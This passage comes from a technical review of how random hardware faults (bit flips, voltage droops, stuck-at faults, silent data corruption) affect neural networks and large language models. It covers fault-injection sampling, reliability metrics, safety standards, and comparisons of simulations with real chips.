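The damage from a bit flip depends on the number's value as well as the bit's position. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number makes 0.25 enormous, but turns 0 into 2 and 3 into almost 0. Sampling flips without accounting for the value wastes many injections on values where the outcome is nearly always the same.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this to reduce the sample. Their method has five steps:

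1. Run the network without faults and count how often each value occurs in each layer. (For faults in weights, the counts come directly from the stored weights.)
2. For each layer and bit position, divide the range of values into intervals within which a flip causes a change of similar size. A regression tree, a simple model that repeatedly splits a range in two, chooses the boundaries. It produces at most about 15 intervals.
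3. Give each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on the average size of the change.
4. Allocate injections in proportion to W × √(r × (1 − r)), where W is the share of values that fall in the interval. Common intervals get more injections, and so do those with a score near 0.5, where the outcome is hardest to predict.
5. Measure the failure rate in each interval and average the rates, weighting each by W.

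The last step corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each interval's failure rate by the share of values in that interval. If 90% of values lie in an interval where 1% of flips cause a failure, and 10% lie in one where 60% do, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, regardless of how many injections each interval received.

Bires and colleagues tested errors in the activations of ResNet8, a network small enough for them to try every possible flip as well. All the sampling methods aimed for a 1% margin at 99% confidence:

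| Method | Injections | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible flip | 9,437,184 | not given |
| Earlier method, sample size fixed in advance | 740,354 | 7 h 13 min |
| Earlier method, in rounds | 979,021 | 9 h 35 min |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 min |

TreeFI's average errors were within the 1% target and smaller than those of the earlier methods around the most vulnerable layers and bits. Across five networks, it needed on average 44.9 times fewer activation injections than the earlier fixed-size method, and up to 72.1 times fewer. For weights, it needed 11.2 times fewer on average. The saving was larger for activations partly because the earlier method was designed for weights and works less well on activations.

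The risk score is a guess about which flips matter, and a bad guess can leave too few injections in an important interval. When Bires and colleagues varied the two settings that control the score, 60 of 88 combinations stayed within the target. Most of the very steep scores failed because they concentrated the injections too narrowly.

Bires and colleagues tested only single flips in 32-bit numbers. They expect the method to extend to quantised integers, such as the 8-bit integers many low-energy devices use, but the saving there may be much smaller. Flipping a given bit of an 8-bit integer changes it by the same number of steps whatever its value, so the regression tree would have no difference in size to split on.

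### What to measure

No single number describes how a network behaves under faults. The main measures are:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy under faults | Share of answers in the faulty runs that match the true label |
| Share of changed answers | Share of answers that differ from the fault-free run |
| Silent corruption rate | Share of injected faults that give a wrong result without a crash or warning |
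| Crash rate | Share of runs that end without a usable answer |
| Missed deadlines | Share of answers that arrive after a fixed time limit |
| Worst decile | Average accuracy of the worst 10% of simulated chips |

The drop in accuracy can be much smaller than the share of answers that faults change. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Faults then make 50 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, and change 20 wrong answers to different wrong ones. Accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, from 90% to 88%, but 10% of the answers have changed. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid accidental corrections by injecting faults only on images that the network labels correctly without faults.

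The silent corruption rate depends on which outputs count as wrong. For classifiers, Chen and colleagues count any misclassification. This doesn't work for networks that output a steering angle, because almost any fault will move the angle slightly, so they set four error thresholds for these networks, from 15 to 120 degrees. A 20-degree error, which might be dangerous on the road, counts as corruption only at the lowest threshold.

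Gräfe and colleagues monitor the network for infinite and "not a number" values, and can report a separate rate for errors that the system detects but can't correct. A tester should count these errors as detected only if the finished device will make the same check.

Software fault-injection tools give little information about crashes and missed deadlines. TensorFI, for example, assumes that a fault never changes the structure of the graph, so every operation still runs in the right order. Run times on a workstation also don't predict those on a microcontroller. To measure how often crashes and missed deadlines occur, testers need the actual device or a circuit-level simulation that includes the control logic.

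The worst decile is included because an average over chips can be misleading. Suppose two networks are each tested on 100 simulated chips. The first has an accuracy of 88% on every chip. The second reaches 96% on 90 chips and 16% on the other ten. Both average 88%, but one in ten buyers of the second would get a device that hardly works. A manufacturer that tests every chip before sale might still prefer the second network and discard the bad chips, but one that can't afford to do this should choose the first.

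### Safety standards and the EU AI Act

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, covers malfunctions, including random hardware failures. Chen and colleagues give its limit for the strictest safety level, ASIL D, as 10 failures per billion hours of operation, though they take the figure from a chip-design company's white paper. *Whose Fault Is It*, a paper on fault analysis for this standard, describes how to estimate the required rates by sampling random pairs of a signal and a clock cycle.

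The limit on dangerous failures determines how precise a test must be. Suppose the limit is 10 per billion hours, and a chip has 1,000 bit flips in that time. It meets the limit only if no more than 1% of the flips cause a dangerous failure. A test that estimates this share at 0.5%, with a margin of error of 1 percentage point, can't show whether the chip meets the limit, because the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 15 dangerous failures per billion hours.

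ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers both random hardware errors and wrong outputs from a model running on working hardware. ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard, is the main standard for deliberate attacks on vehicles.

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and gives redundancy, such as backup plans, as one way to achieve this. Article 15(5) covers unauthorised people who exploit a system's weaknesses, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers should address where appropriate. These duties don't apply yet. Neither paragraph sets a bit error rate, a pixel limit or an acceptable share of wrong answers, so manufacturers will have to choose and justify these numbers, at least until technical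 standards set them.

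## What the tests have found

Early tests simulated an unstable supply voltage directly. Most later ones flip bits at random, which works on far larger models but is less closely tied to voltage. Unless noted, the networks below had no special training or protection against faults.

### Simulated changes in voltage

Jiao and colleagues tested a convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. They ran both under twenty operating conditions that varied in voltage and temperature. The resulting timing errors reduced accuracy significantly, even though neural networks cope well with noisy data. One possible reason is that timing errors often strike the top bits of a sum, as they did in Maras and colleagues' later simulation.

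A follow-up, *Vulnerability of Hardware Neural Networks to Dynamic Operation Point Variations* (2020), reports that both kinds of network may fail with voltage droops as small as 20 mV. It also explores two designs that might cope better. Binarised networks restrict weights and activations to two values, and LBPNet uses local binary patterns, which compare the brightness of nearby pixels. These simple operations usually need shorter chains of logic gates, so signals have more time to spare before the next clock tick.

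The 20 mV figure depends as much on the chip as on the network. Under the earlier delay formula, with the same illustrative constants, a droop from 0.90 V to 0.88 V slows a path by only 2.6%, so the path misses the clock tick only if it already used more than about 97% of the clock period. The same droop from 0.50 V slows the path by about 16%.

Measurements on real chips support this reading. The FPGA boards that Salami and colleagues tested had 280 mV of margin below their nominal voltage, so a 20 mV drop from nominal would have made no difference. The same drop from their lowest safe voltage would have taken them two thirds of the way to a crash. On the Intel processor that Islam and colleagues undervolted, lowering the voltage by 8 mV was enough to raise the error rate 10,000-fold. Both studies used steady voltages, so they confirm how abruptly errors begin but don't show what a droop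 of a few nanoseconds does.

Vialatte and Leduc-Primeau got more encouraging results in 2017 with the two simplified error models described earlier. They trained many perceptrons and convolutional networks of different sizes to read handwritten digits. When about one output in 1,000 was wrong, a larger network could often match the accuracy of a smaller, fault-free one. When the hardware detected each error and replaced the value with 0, some convolutional networks tolerated errors in about one output in 100.

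This worked only up to a threshold, beyond which the extra size needed grew quickly. Stricter accuracy targets lowered the threshold. The networks' activation function also helped by limiting every output to between 0 and 1, so no single error could become very large. Each simulation used only ten random draws of the errors, too few to learn much about rare failures.

### Why most flips do nothing and a few ruin the network

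Networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers usually have no such limit. In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in the stored parameters (the weights and the few other numbers learned in training) of 19 image classifiers. They were studying attacks, but they counted harmful bits across whole models, so their counts also give the odds that a random flip does harm.

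Researchers tested individual bit flips in 19 image classifiers. They tested every bit in eight small digit classifiers, only the exponent bits in six classifiers of small colour photographs, and only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters in five large ImageNet classifiers. They counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits reduced accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. Most models had at least one flip that removed over 90% of their original accuracy.

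This seems to contradict older evidence that networks tolerate damage. Hong and colleagues cite a classifier that lost at most 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters.

Counting the harmful flips resolves much of the contradiction. One of the photograph classifiers, a version of AlexNet, had about 2.5 million parameters and therefore 80 million bits. About 1.19 million flips were harmful, almost exactly one for each vulnerable parameter, so a random flip had a 1.5% chance of doing serious damage. Even if every harmful flip reduced the classifier to guessing among its ten classes, and the other flips did nothing, average accuracy after one flip would fall only from 84% to about 83%. A tester who reported only that average would conclude that the network was robust, despite the harmful flips.

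With 50 random bit flips, the chance that at least one is harmful is above 50%. Among 2,600 flips, about 38 would be harmful, so the older result probably involved milder errors or a number format with a smaller range.

Several properties of the network affect the damage:

- **Bit position and direction.** The top exponent bit caused most of the harm. The next three bits are already 1 in most weights, so they can only flip to 0, which makes the number smaller. In the five models where Hong and colleagues compared directions, no flip from 1 to 0 was harmful.
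- **Activation function.** ReLU usually removes the effect of a huge negative weight, because the sum becomes negative. When the researchers replaced it in one digit classifier with PReLU, which lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%. ReLU6, which also caps outputs at 6, reduced it from 47% to 3% in an AlexNet.
- **Layer.** In a digit classifier with ReLU, huge negative weights were still harmful in the first and last layers. The last layer has no ReLU after it. For the first, Hong and colleagues suggest that a bad weight acts much like a corrupted input.
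- **Width.** Doubling the width of the layers left the vulnerable share almost unchanged, at about 50% in one pair of models and 47% in another. The wider network simply had more vulnerable parameters.
- **Number format.** Quantising or binarising the parameters of a digit classifier reduced the vulnerable share from 50% to 1–2%.

Two common training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation, together lowered the share of vulnerable weights by a few percentage points at most. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and batch normalisation rescales the values between layers. Both tend to keep weights small, but a small weight still has a 0 in its top exponent bit.

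The result for binarised parameters only indirectly supports the interest in binarised networks in the 2020 voltage study, because the result concerns flips in stored numbers, whereas a voltage droop mostly causes timing errors.

### Faults in language models

Researchers have also injected faults into large language models. Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023) tested models with up to 223 million parameters in *Resilience Assessment of Large Language Models under Transient Hardware Faults*, and since 2025 others have tested models with billions. Large language models use the transformer architecture, a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A final layer scores every possible next token. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the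 process, so a wrong token becomes part of the input for all later ones.

Four later studies tested different kinds of random fault. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, assumed that error correction repairs single flipped bits in a graphics processor's memory, so they flipped two bits in each weight they corrupted. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped only one bit, because not all of this memory is fully protected. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, corrupted registers on a real A100 graphics processor as it executed instructions. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped weight bits at a set rate to imitate errors in on-chip SRAM.

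| Study | Models | Tasks | Fault | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Mainly three general models with 7–8 billion parameters | Nine datasets, including multiple choice, maths and translation | One or two flips in a computed value, or two in a weight | Scores 2.28% lower on average, 13.09% at worst |
| Huang and colleagues | Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma, 3.8–8.5 billion | 13, including multiple choice, maths and code | One flip in a computed value or a weight | Accuracy up to about 5 percentage points lower, averaged over the models |
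| Chai and colleagues | Six from the GPT2, Llama and Qwen families, 0.1–3.2 billion | Six, including maths and summaries | One to eight flips in registers | 21.7% of runs abnormal with one fault, 85.6% with eight |
| Wen and colleagues | Eleven or more, 1–8 billion | Competition maths and programming | Flips in weights at rates from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ | Faulty reasoning at low rates, garbled text at high ones |

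Sun and colleagues found that a corrupted weight did more damage than a corrupted result because of how the errors spread through the layers. The model's internal values form a grid with one row per token and one column per feature. The model uses each weight for every token, so a corrupted weight affects an entire column, and the next layer spreads the error across the whole grid. A corrupted result affects only one token's row at first, and a normalisation step often shrinks the error before attention passes it to other tokens. A corrupted weight also remains while the model generates the rest of its answer.

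Huang and colleagues also found that corrupted weights did more harm than corrupted results on programming tasks. When faults were injected while the model read the prompt, corrupted weights reduced average accuracy from 42.43% to 38.23%, and corrupted results reduced it to 40.18%. But corrupted results did more harm when the fault came as the model produced its first token. On a set of yes-or-no questions, they reduced average accuracy from 83.71% to 79.47%, while corrupted weights reduced it only to 83.12%.

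The tests on the A100 also reveal failures that the other three methods would miss. Many registers hold memory addresses, so a flip often made the program crash. In the lower bits, about 17% of flips caused a crash and fewer than 1% caused a silent error. The faults seem to act independently. If each has a 21.7% chance of causing trouble, eight independent faults should cause trouble in 86% of runs, almost exactly what Chai and colleagues measured.

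### The most sensitive parts

The studies differ on which part of a language model is weakest, partly because they measure weakness differently. Chai and colleagues measured how often the final text changed, counting only cases where a part's output was already wrong. By this measure the final scoring layer was the weakest part in all six models, reaching 18% in the smallest Qwen. Attention and the MLP were at about 3–6%, and normalisation was generally below 2%. This makes sense because nothing after the scoring layer can correct its errors.

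Wen and colleagues applied the same error rate per bit to each part in turn. Attention and the MLP failed first, followed by the scoring layer and then the embedding table, which turns each input token into numbers. The MLP holds over 60% of the parameters in most of these models, so it received the most flips. The embedding table may be the least sensitive because the model reads only the rows for tokens that occur in the text, and a flip in any other row has no effect.

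Inside the MLP, one matrix expands the list of values and another shrinks it. Huang and colleagues injected faults into the last block and found that the shrinking matrix was the block's most vulnerable part in all three models. Faults there reduced accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by about 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers suggest that expanding spreads an error thinly while shrinking concentrates it, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

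They also report that the last three or four blocks are more sensitive than the others, though the difference was small. In Phi, faults in the first 29 blocks left accuracy on a science quiz between 81.26% and 82.21%, and faults in the last three left it at just over 80%. Chai and colleagues found no such pattern. In one Llama model the first layer was by far the most vulnerable, and in GPT2-large the vulnerable layers were scattered throughout the model. An engineer who wants to protect only a few layers would need to test the particular model to find out which ones matter most.

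### Whether an error spreads through later text

A single fault can change everything the model writes after it. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a fault turned a plus sign into a minus sign in the second step of a maths problem, and the model carried the mistake through to a wrong final answer. This can also happen without a hardware fault. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that tiny rounding differences in early tokens can grow into entirely different chains of reasoning.

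But the model often recovers. Huang and colleagues took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. At most positions, nearly all the final answers stayed correct, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10%. The researchers suspect that errors matter most in tokens the reasoning depends on, such as numbers in a calculation, and make little difference in words like "the". Errors early in an answer were also harder to recover from than later ones.

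Writing out its reasoning gives a model more chances to recover from a fault. Sun and colleagues compared answers that included written reasoning with answers to prompts that asked for only the final number. When a fault corrupted a result during the written reasoning, accuracy hardly changed. Corrupted weights still reduced accuracy by roughly 10%, less than they did without written reasoning. Keeping several candidate texts and choosing the most probable one also helped, mainly in models specialised for translation or summaries, and keeping just two gave most of the benefit.

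Language models also store intermediate values for the text so far in a key-value cache, so that they don't have to recompute them for every token. An error there could affect many later tokens, but in Huang and colleagues' tests on a science quiz, flips in the cache reduced accuracy by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points, less than flips in the weights did. Faults in some layers' caches reduced it much more. In Phi, accuracy was 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.33% with faults in layer 9's.

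The visible damage depends on how many bits flip. At the lowest error rates, Wen and colleagues mostly saw fluent text with faulty reasoning. As the rate rose, some maths answers stopped early or mixed English and Chinese, and eventually the models produced meaningless tokens. Huang and colleagues also saw DeepSeek switch to Chinese after a single flip. In Sun and colleagues' tests, most wrong maths answers also looked normal, except in Qwen with corrupted weights. A user would probably notice garbled text but could miss one wrong sign in a fluent answer, which is an example of silent data corruption.

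### How the number format changes the result

Many language models use one of two common 16-bit number formats, FP16 or BF16. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and BF16 has 8, the same as a 32-bit floating-point number. If the top exponent bit of 0.25 flips, the value becomes 16,384 in FP16 and about 8.5 × 10³⁷ in BF16. Both errors are large, but later steps are more likely to limit the effect of the FP16 error.

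Sun and colleagues tested Qwen in three floating-point formats. FP16 was the most robust, followed by the 32-bit format and then BF16. BF16 has the same range as the 32-bit format, but a random bit flip is twice as likely to hit the top exponent bit in a 16-bit number as in a 32-bit one. Versions of Qwen with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights kept nearly all their accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the same order, with integers first.

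The integer result is limited because Sun and colleagues describe flips only in the weights themselves. A quantised model also has to store its scales, often as floating-point numbers, and a flip in a scale would change every weight that uses it.

The position of the flipped bit matters as much in language models as in image classifiers. In Phi, flips in the top exponent bit reduced accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84% to 62.79%, while flips elsewhere left it above 80%. For some bits, accuracy was as high as 92.89%, better than without faults, so these figures probably contain a lot of noise. On the A100, flipping the top exponent bit caused silent errors in up to about 24% of runs, compared with under 1% for low bits.

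### Which patterns recur

The best-supported finding is that faults in the top exponent bit are dangerous. This pattern appears in digit classifiers with about 20,000 parameters and in language models with 8 billion, and in weights, computed values and registers. Number formats with a small range also tolerate faults better in both image classifiers and language models.

The results on model size are mostly consistent once the number of faults is taken into account. With one fault per answer, Sun and colleagues found no clear trend between Qwen models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each family was less likely to fail. Wen and colleagues, however, saw some larger models degrade at lower error rates than smaller ones. At a fixed error rate per bit, a larger model has more flipped bits. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a model with 7 billion 16-bit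 weights has about 112 wrong bits, about seven of which are top exponent bits, while a model with 1.5 billion has about 24, of which one or two are top exponent bits. Similarly, when Hong and colleagues widened image classifiers, the share of vulnerable parameters stayed the same but their number grew.

The same arithmetic shows that low-voltage memory would be difficult to use with an unprotected language model. Wen and colleagues give 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ as a typical error rate for SRAM at reduced voltage. At those rates, every corrupted output from the programming models they tested was garbled text. One of the FPGA boards described earlier reached an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ before it crashed. Chen, Tan and colleagues write in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that small or old devices are a particular concern because they often lack error correction.

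The effect of task difficulty is much less settled. Sun and colleagues found school maths problems the most vulnerable task, with scores 3.85% lower on average, and scores fell about twice as much on tasks that require written answers as on multiple choice. Chai and colleagues found the same maths dataset relatively robust, but they used only one example from each dataset because each run was so slow, so their ranking may reflect the examples more than the tasks. Wen and colleagues report that performance collapses more abruptly on programming than on maths, but they used different models for the two, so the effect of the task is hard to separate from that of the model.

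Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their MLPs (the "experts") for each token, also gave conflicting results. On multiple-choice questions, Sun and colleagues found one slightly more vulnerable than a comparable ordinary model. Huang and colleagues found another more robust to corrupted weights, because many bit flips landed in parts that the model didn't use. Each study tested one such model. Both groups identified the router, the small layer that chooses the experts, as a weak point. When Sun and colleagues corrupted only the router, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and about half of those runs produced different text.

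Several other findings are based on very little evidence. The jump to 99% vulnerable parameters with PReLU comes from one digit classifier. The evidence that a larger network can compensate for faulty arithmetic comes only from digit classifiers, and the severe losses in spiking networks described earlier come from a network of 200 neurons. None of the four language-model studies derived its errors from a supply voltage, so none has a result comparable to the 20 mV one.

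## Whether simulated faults match real hardware

A fault simulation estimates how much accuracy falls if errors occur in certain places, at a certain rate and in a certain pattern. Applying that estimate to a real device requires evidence that the device's errors match those assumptions. Testers can get this evidence by measuring the errors a real chip makes, or by running the network on the chip and comparing the results with the prediction. Researchers have measured errors more often than they have checked predictions, and many measurements do not fit the simplest fault model, in which every bit is equally likely to flip.

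### An undervolted graphics processor

Omidi and colleagues measured errors on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics processor before studying whether training at low voltage helps a network resist pixel attacks. They multiplied the same two arrays of numbers a billion times at the card's lowest stable voltage, then compared the results bit by bit with those at nominal voltage. Nearly all the bit flips were in the mantissa, mostly in its less significant bits. A trained network was almost exactly as accurate at low voltage as at nominal voltage. For the networks they later trained, the lowest usable voltage was 0.806 or 0.837 V, down from 1.031 V, with the clock unchanged at 1,980 MHz.

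A model of uniform bit flips would have predicted far worse errors. A quarter of the flips would land in the exponent, and about 3.1% of all flips would hit its top bit, which does the most damage. By contrast, a flip in any of the 12 lowest mantissa bits changes a number by at most 0.024%.

Omidi and colleagues conclude that the errors were too small to change the network's answers, but the errors may also have been too rare. If one multiplication in a billion goes wrong and an inference needs 100 million, about nine inferences in ten contain no error, whichever bits are at risk. The study also doesn't describe a comparison between two runs at nominal voltage, which would have shown whether some of the differences in the low bits came from ordinary variation in the order of additions.

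The choice of a stable setting also helps explain why the graphics card result is compatible with the FPGA result described earlier. The FPGA boards lost accuracy because the researchers kept lowering the voltage into the critical region, whereas the graphics card stayed at a setting where it could reliably finish a training run.

For the same reason, the card's errors are weak evidence of how SRAM behaves below its minimum voltage. They seem to have come from arithmetic circuits, where a bit's position affects how likely it is to be wrong. Memory cells are all built alike, so the cell holding a weight's highest bit is as likely to fail as the one holding its lowest. The card's on-chip memory was probably still working, since frequent errors in stored instructions or addresses would have crashed the card.

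### Error patterns from real SRAM

Stutz and colleagues compared their random bit error model with real memory more directly. They took maps of failing cells measured on SRAM chips at several voltages and applied those errors to the 8-bit weights of a classifier of small colour photographs. An error's effect depends on which weight occupies the bad cell, so they repeated the test with the weights starting at different places in the memory and averaged the results. The classifier had trained with random bit errors and with limits on the size of its weights:

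| Chip | Pattern of errors | Bit error rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | Scattered | 0.86% | 6.14% |
| Chip 1 | Scattered | 2.75% | 7.58% |
| Chip 2 | Along columns, mostly 0 to 1 | 0.14% | 5.34% |
| Chip 2 | Along columns, mostly 0 to 1 | 1.08% | 7.34% |

Similar classifiers misclassified about 5% of inputs without any bit errors, so the training worked well on both chips, even though it never included errors in columns. But accuracy fell almost as much on chip 2, at a bit error rate of 1.08%, as on chip 1 at 2.75%, so the bit error rate alone was not enough to predict the loss.

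A failed column can be so harmful because it may hold the same bit of many weights. Suppose a memory has 512 rows of 64 bits, with eight weights in each row. If a column of top bits fails, 512 weights have a wrong top bit, whereas 512 scattered errors would hit only about 64 top bits. If the column holds lowest bits instead, the failure would hardly affect the network. Column failures therefore make the damage vary much more between chips, or between arrangements of the weights, than scattered errors do.

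This experiment is good evidence that the protective training carries over to real error patterns. It is weaker evidence that random bit flips predict how an ordinary network would behave on chip 2, because the tested networks had been trained to tolerate errors. The classifier also ran in software with the measured errors added to its weights, not on the low-voltage chips.

A network trained to tolerate one chip's exact faults can fail when those faults change. Stutz and colleagues trained another classifier on a single fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits wrong, and it gave 7.87% wrong answers on that pattern. They then reduced the bit error rate to 1%, as a higher voltage would, so that every remaining error was one the network had seen in training. The share of wrong answers rose to 14.14%, presumably because the network had learned to compensate for particular wrong values and did worse when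 some of them were corrected. A version with limited weights gave 7.41% wrong answers on its own pattern at 2.5%, but 61.59% on random patterns at the same rate. The researchers saw the same problem when they trained on patterns measured from real chips.

### Faults that software injection misses

A fault in the circuit that does the arithmetic can affect far more of the computation than one wrong weight or activation does.

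In *On the resilience of INT8 Quantized Neural Networks on Low-Power RISC-V Devices*, Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) at the Politecnico di Torino simulated such faults in the integer multiplier of a small processor core for very low-power devices. Their software sent every multiplication in the convolutional layers through a gate-by-gate model of the multiplier, with one wire stuck at 0 or 1. Two 8-bit numbers can form only 65,536 pairs, so the researchers calculated all the faulty products once per fault and stored them in a table. This avoided most of the computation normally needed to simulate a circuit and reduced the time per inference to 7–8 milliseconds.

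The experiment covered a sample of 1,174 of the 3,216 possible faults, each tested on 2,000 images. Accuracy fell by an average of 72.7 percentage points across eight 8-bit classifiers of small photographs. For one of them, a ResNet18, it fell from 92.80% to 20.79%. For another version of ResNet18, trained on traffic signs, it fell from 93.10% to 26.29%.

Most faults either lowered accuracy only slightly or reduced it to chance, so few had an effect near the average. For the ResNet18 whose average accuracy fell to 20.79%, that average is what one would expect if about one fault in eight had no effect and the rest reduced accuracy to chance, which is 10% for ten classes.

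The damage is so large because the core keeps reusing the same multiplier. Suppose the bit worth 4,096 in its output is stuck at 1. Small positive products have a 0 there, so each becomes 4,096 too large. Small negative products already have a 1 there in two's complement and don't change. The errors are therefore all positive and can't cancel, so a sum containing 500 small positive products ends up about 2 million too high. The correct total in the example at the start was 6,400.

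Porsia and colleagues say their results contradict earlier findings that quantised networks are robust. But the earlier tests mostly measured something different, and a network may well tolerate one wrong activation yet fail when a large share of its products are wrong. On a chip with thousands of multipliers, one faulty multiplier would handle only a small share of the products. The study also didn't test a floating-point multiplier, so it doesn't show that quantisation made the networks more fragile.

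A stuck wire differs from a supply fluctuation, which can make signals arrive late and cause errors only for some pairs of multiplied numbers. But the slow paths of a shared multiplier would also be used throughout the network, so a test that corrupts one value per inference could understate the damage from late signals as well as from a stuck wire.

Researchers at NVIDIA and Duke University carried out a much larger circuit simulation. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, used a gate-level model of a data-centre graphics processor, cut down to two of its many processor blocks. They injected stuck-at faults one at a time while the model ran 63 small test programs, which took over three million hours of simulation. About 25,000 runs ended in silent data corruption, and their outputs contained about 600 million wrong values:

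- About 50.7% of the wrong values were zeros, 48.3% were other ordinary numbers, and only 1.0% were infinite or "not a number".
- Among the other ordinary numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in just one bit.
- High bits flipped less often than low ones, and exponent bits flipped least.
- Wrong values often recurred at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8th or 16th position, because the processor handles data in groups.

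The rarity of exponent flips fits the measurements on the RTX 3090. The test programs may partly explain the many zeros. Their output memory was initially all zeros, so when a fault in the control logic prevented a result from being written, a zero remained. In a program that reuses its memory, the same fault might leave an old activation instead.

Faults in control logic often corrupted 20–75% of a processor block's output, which flipping a single bit in a single activation can't imitate. Tung and colleagues also found about as many crashes, hangs and detected errors (28,000) as silent corruptions (25,000). A software test that only changes numbers would produce few crashes, hangs or detected errors.

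### Physical tests on a low-power accelerator

Circuit simulations still leave out parts of a finished device. Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, studied a real one, a USB stick that runs neural networks at low power. They exposed it to brief external disturbances, under conditions chosen because these often caused faults, and ran three image classifiers on 512 photographs per trial. Each row below covers 256 trials:

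| Network and time of disturbance | No change | Minor change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, during inference | 57% | 0.4% | 24% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, during inference | 48% | 3% | 31% | 19% |
| VGG-11, during inference | 25% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| ResNet-18, before inference | 68% | 0% | 18% | 13% |
| ResNet-50, before inference | 54% | 0% | 27% | 20% |
| VGG-11, before inference | 36% | 23% | 29% | 12% |

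"No change" means that accuracy stayed within one percentage point of normal. In a lasting collapse, accuracy dropped by more than 50 points, to 5% or less, and stayed there until the researchers reloaded the model, which restored normal accuracy in every case. Until then, the stick kept returning answers as usual, so a device that loads its model only once, at start-up, could give wrong answers for months. After a device failure, the researchers had to switch the stick's power off and on again.

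The bottom half of the table shows that a loaded model is also at risk while the stick is idle. A tester who counts only inference time would underestimate the model's exposure. This matters for a sensor that keeps a model in memory all day but uses it for only a few seconds.

Kučerák and colleagues recorded the network's full outputs after 22 of the collapses. In 12, the network gave the same label for every photograph. In the other 10, it still gave many different labels and agreed with the healthy network on about 23% of the photographs. The researchers couldn't tell from the measurements whether the disturbance had corrupted the weights, the program's instructions or the accelerator's settings. A simulation that flips weights covers only one of these possibilities, and one that restores the weights after each image would also miss the fault's persistence from one image to the next.

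The percentages don't predict how often a stick will fail in use, because the researchers chose conditions that produced faults. They tested only one stick and didn't run an equally long series of undisturbed trials. Other devices are more likely to show the same kinds of outcome, including some that last until a reload, than the same exact rates.

### Silent corruption in data centres

Companies with very large numbers of processors have also found silent data corruption in ordinary operation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres cause it. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 computing platforms. Meta's engineering article on its AI hardware (2025) gives a similar figure of about one device in a thousand, compared with one in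 a million for the bit flips that radiation has historically caused.

The affected chips fail repeatedly. Google's known defective processors produced a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days of continuous testing. The median for defective machine-learning accelerators was about one every 45 days.

These errors usually come from defective chips rather than an unstable power supply. Mitra and colleagues blame manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, including some that cause errors only after use. They distinguish these defects from radiation and variations in supply voltage, which engineers can already protect against better. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) also describes manufacturing defects and reports that tracing the resulting errors can take months.

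In *SDCs in the Wild*, ByteDance engineers and their academic colleagues (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) attribute more of the faults to ageing. They examined 23 graphics processors that silently corrupted data. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the cases, while 40%, or only about nine processors, appeared after about a year. According to the chips' vendor, heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance in their computing circuits. The disagreement with Google may be partly about definitions, because Google also counts chips that deteriorate early in their lives as defective.

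Meta reports that these errors also depend on a device's voltage, clock frequency, temperature and age. A small voltage drop might therefore trigger an error in a defective circuit that works at a slightly higher voltage.

The errors also depend heavily on the data. Zheng and colleagues found that standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective processors, because a chip could pass a general test and still fail on the numbers in a particular training run. When they reran the computations that had first exposed the defects, some processors gave a wrong result every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repetitions. A simulation that gives every operation the same chance of error can't reproduce these differences.

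One defective device in a thousand is different from a bit error rate of 0.1%. A simulation at p = 0.1% puts errors in practically every simulated chip that holds a realistic network, but only one in 1,000 data-centre chips is defective. These figures also come from data centres with well-regulated power supplies, so they are of little use for estimating how often a battery-powered sensor will make errors.

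### What to calibrate a simulation against

To simulate a power fluctuation, the tester needs the voltage at the chip over time, measured while the real network is running. A slow meter on the battery may miss a dip that lasts a few nanoseconds.

The next step is to measure how often each kind of circuit makes errors at those voltages. Memory and arithmetic circuits need separate error-rate curves, measured on several chips and at several temperatures. The records should also show which bits fail, in which direction, how many fail together and how long the errors last.

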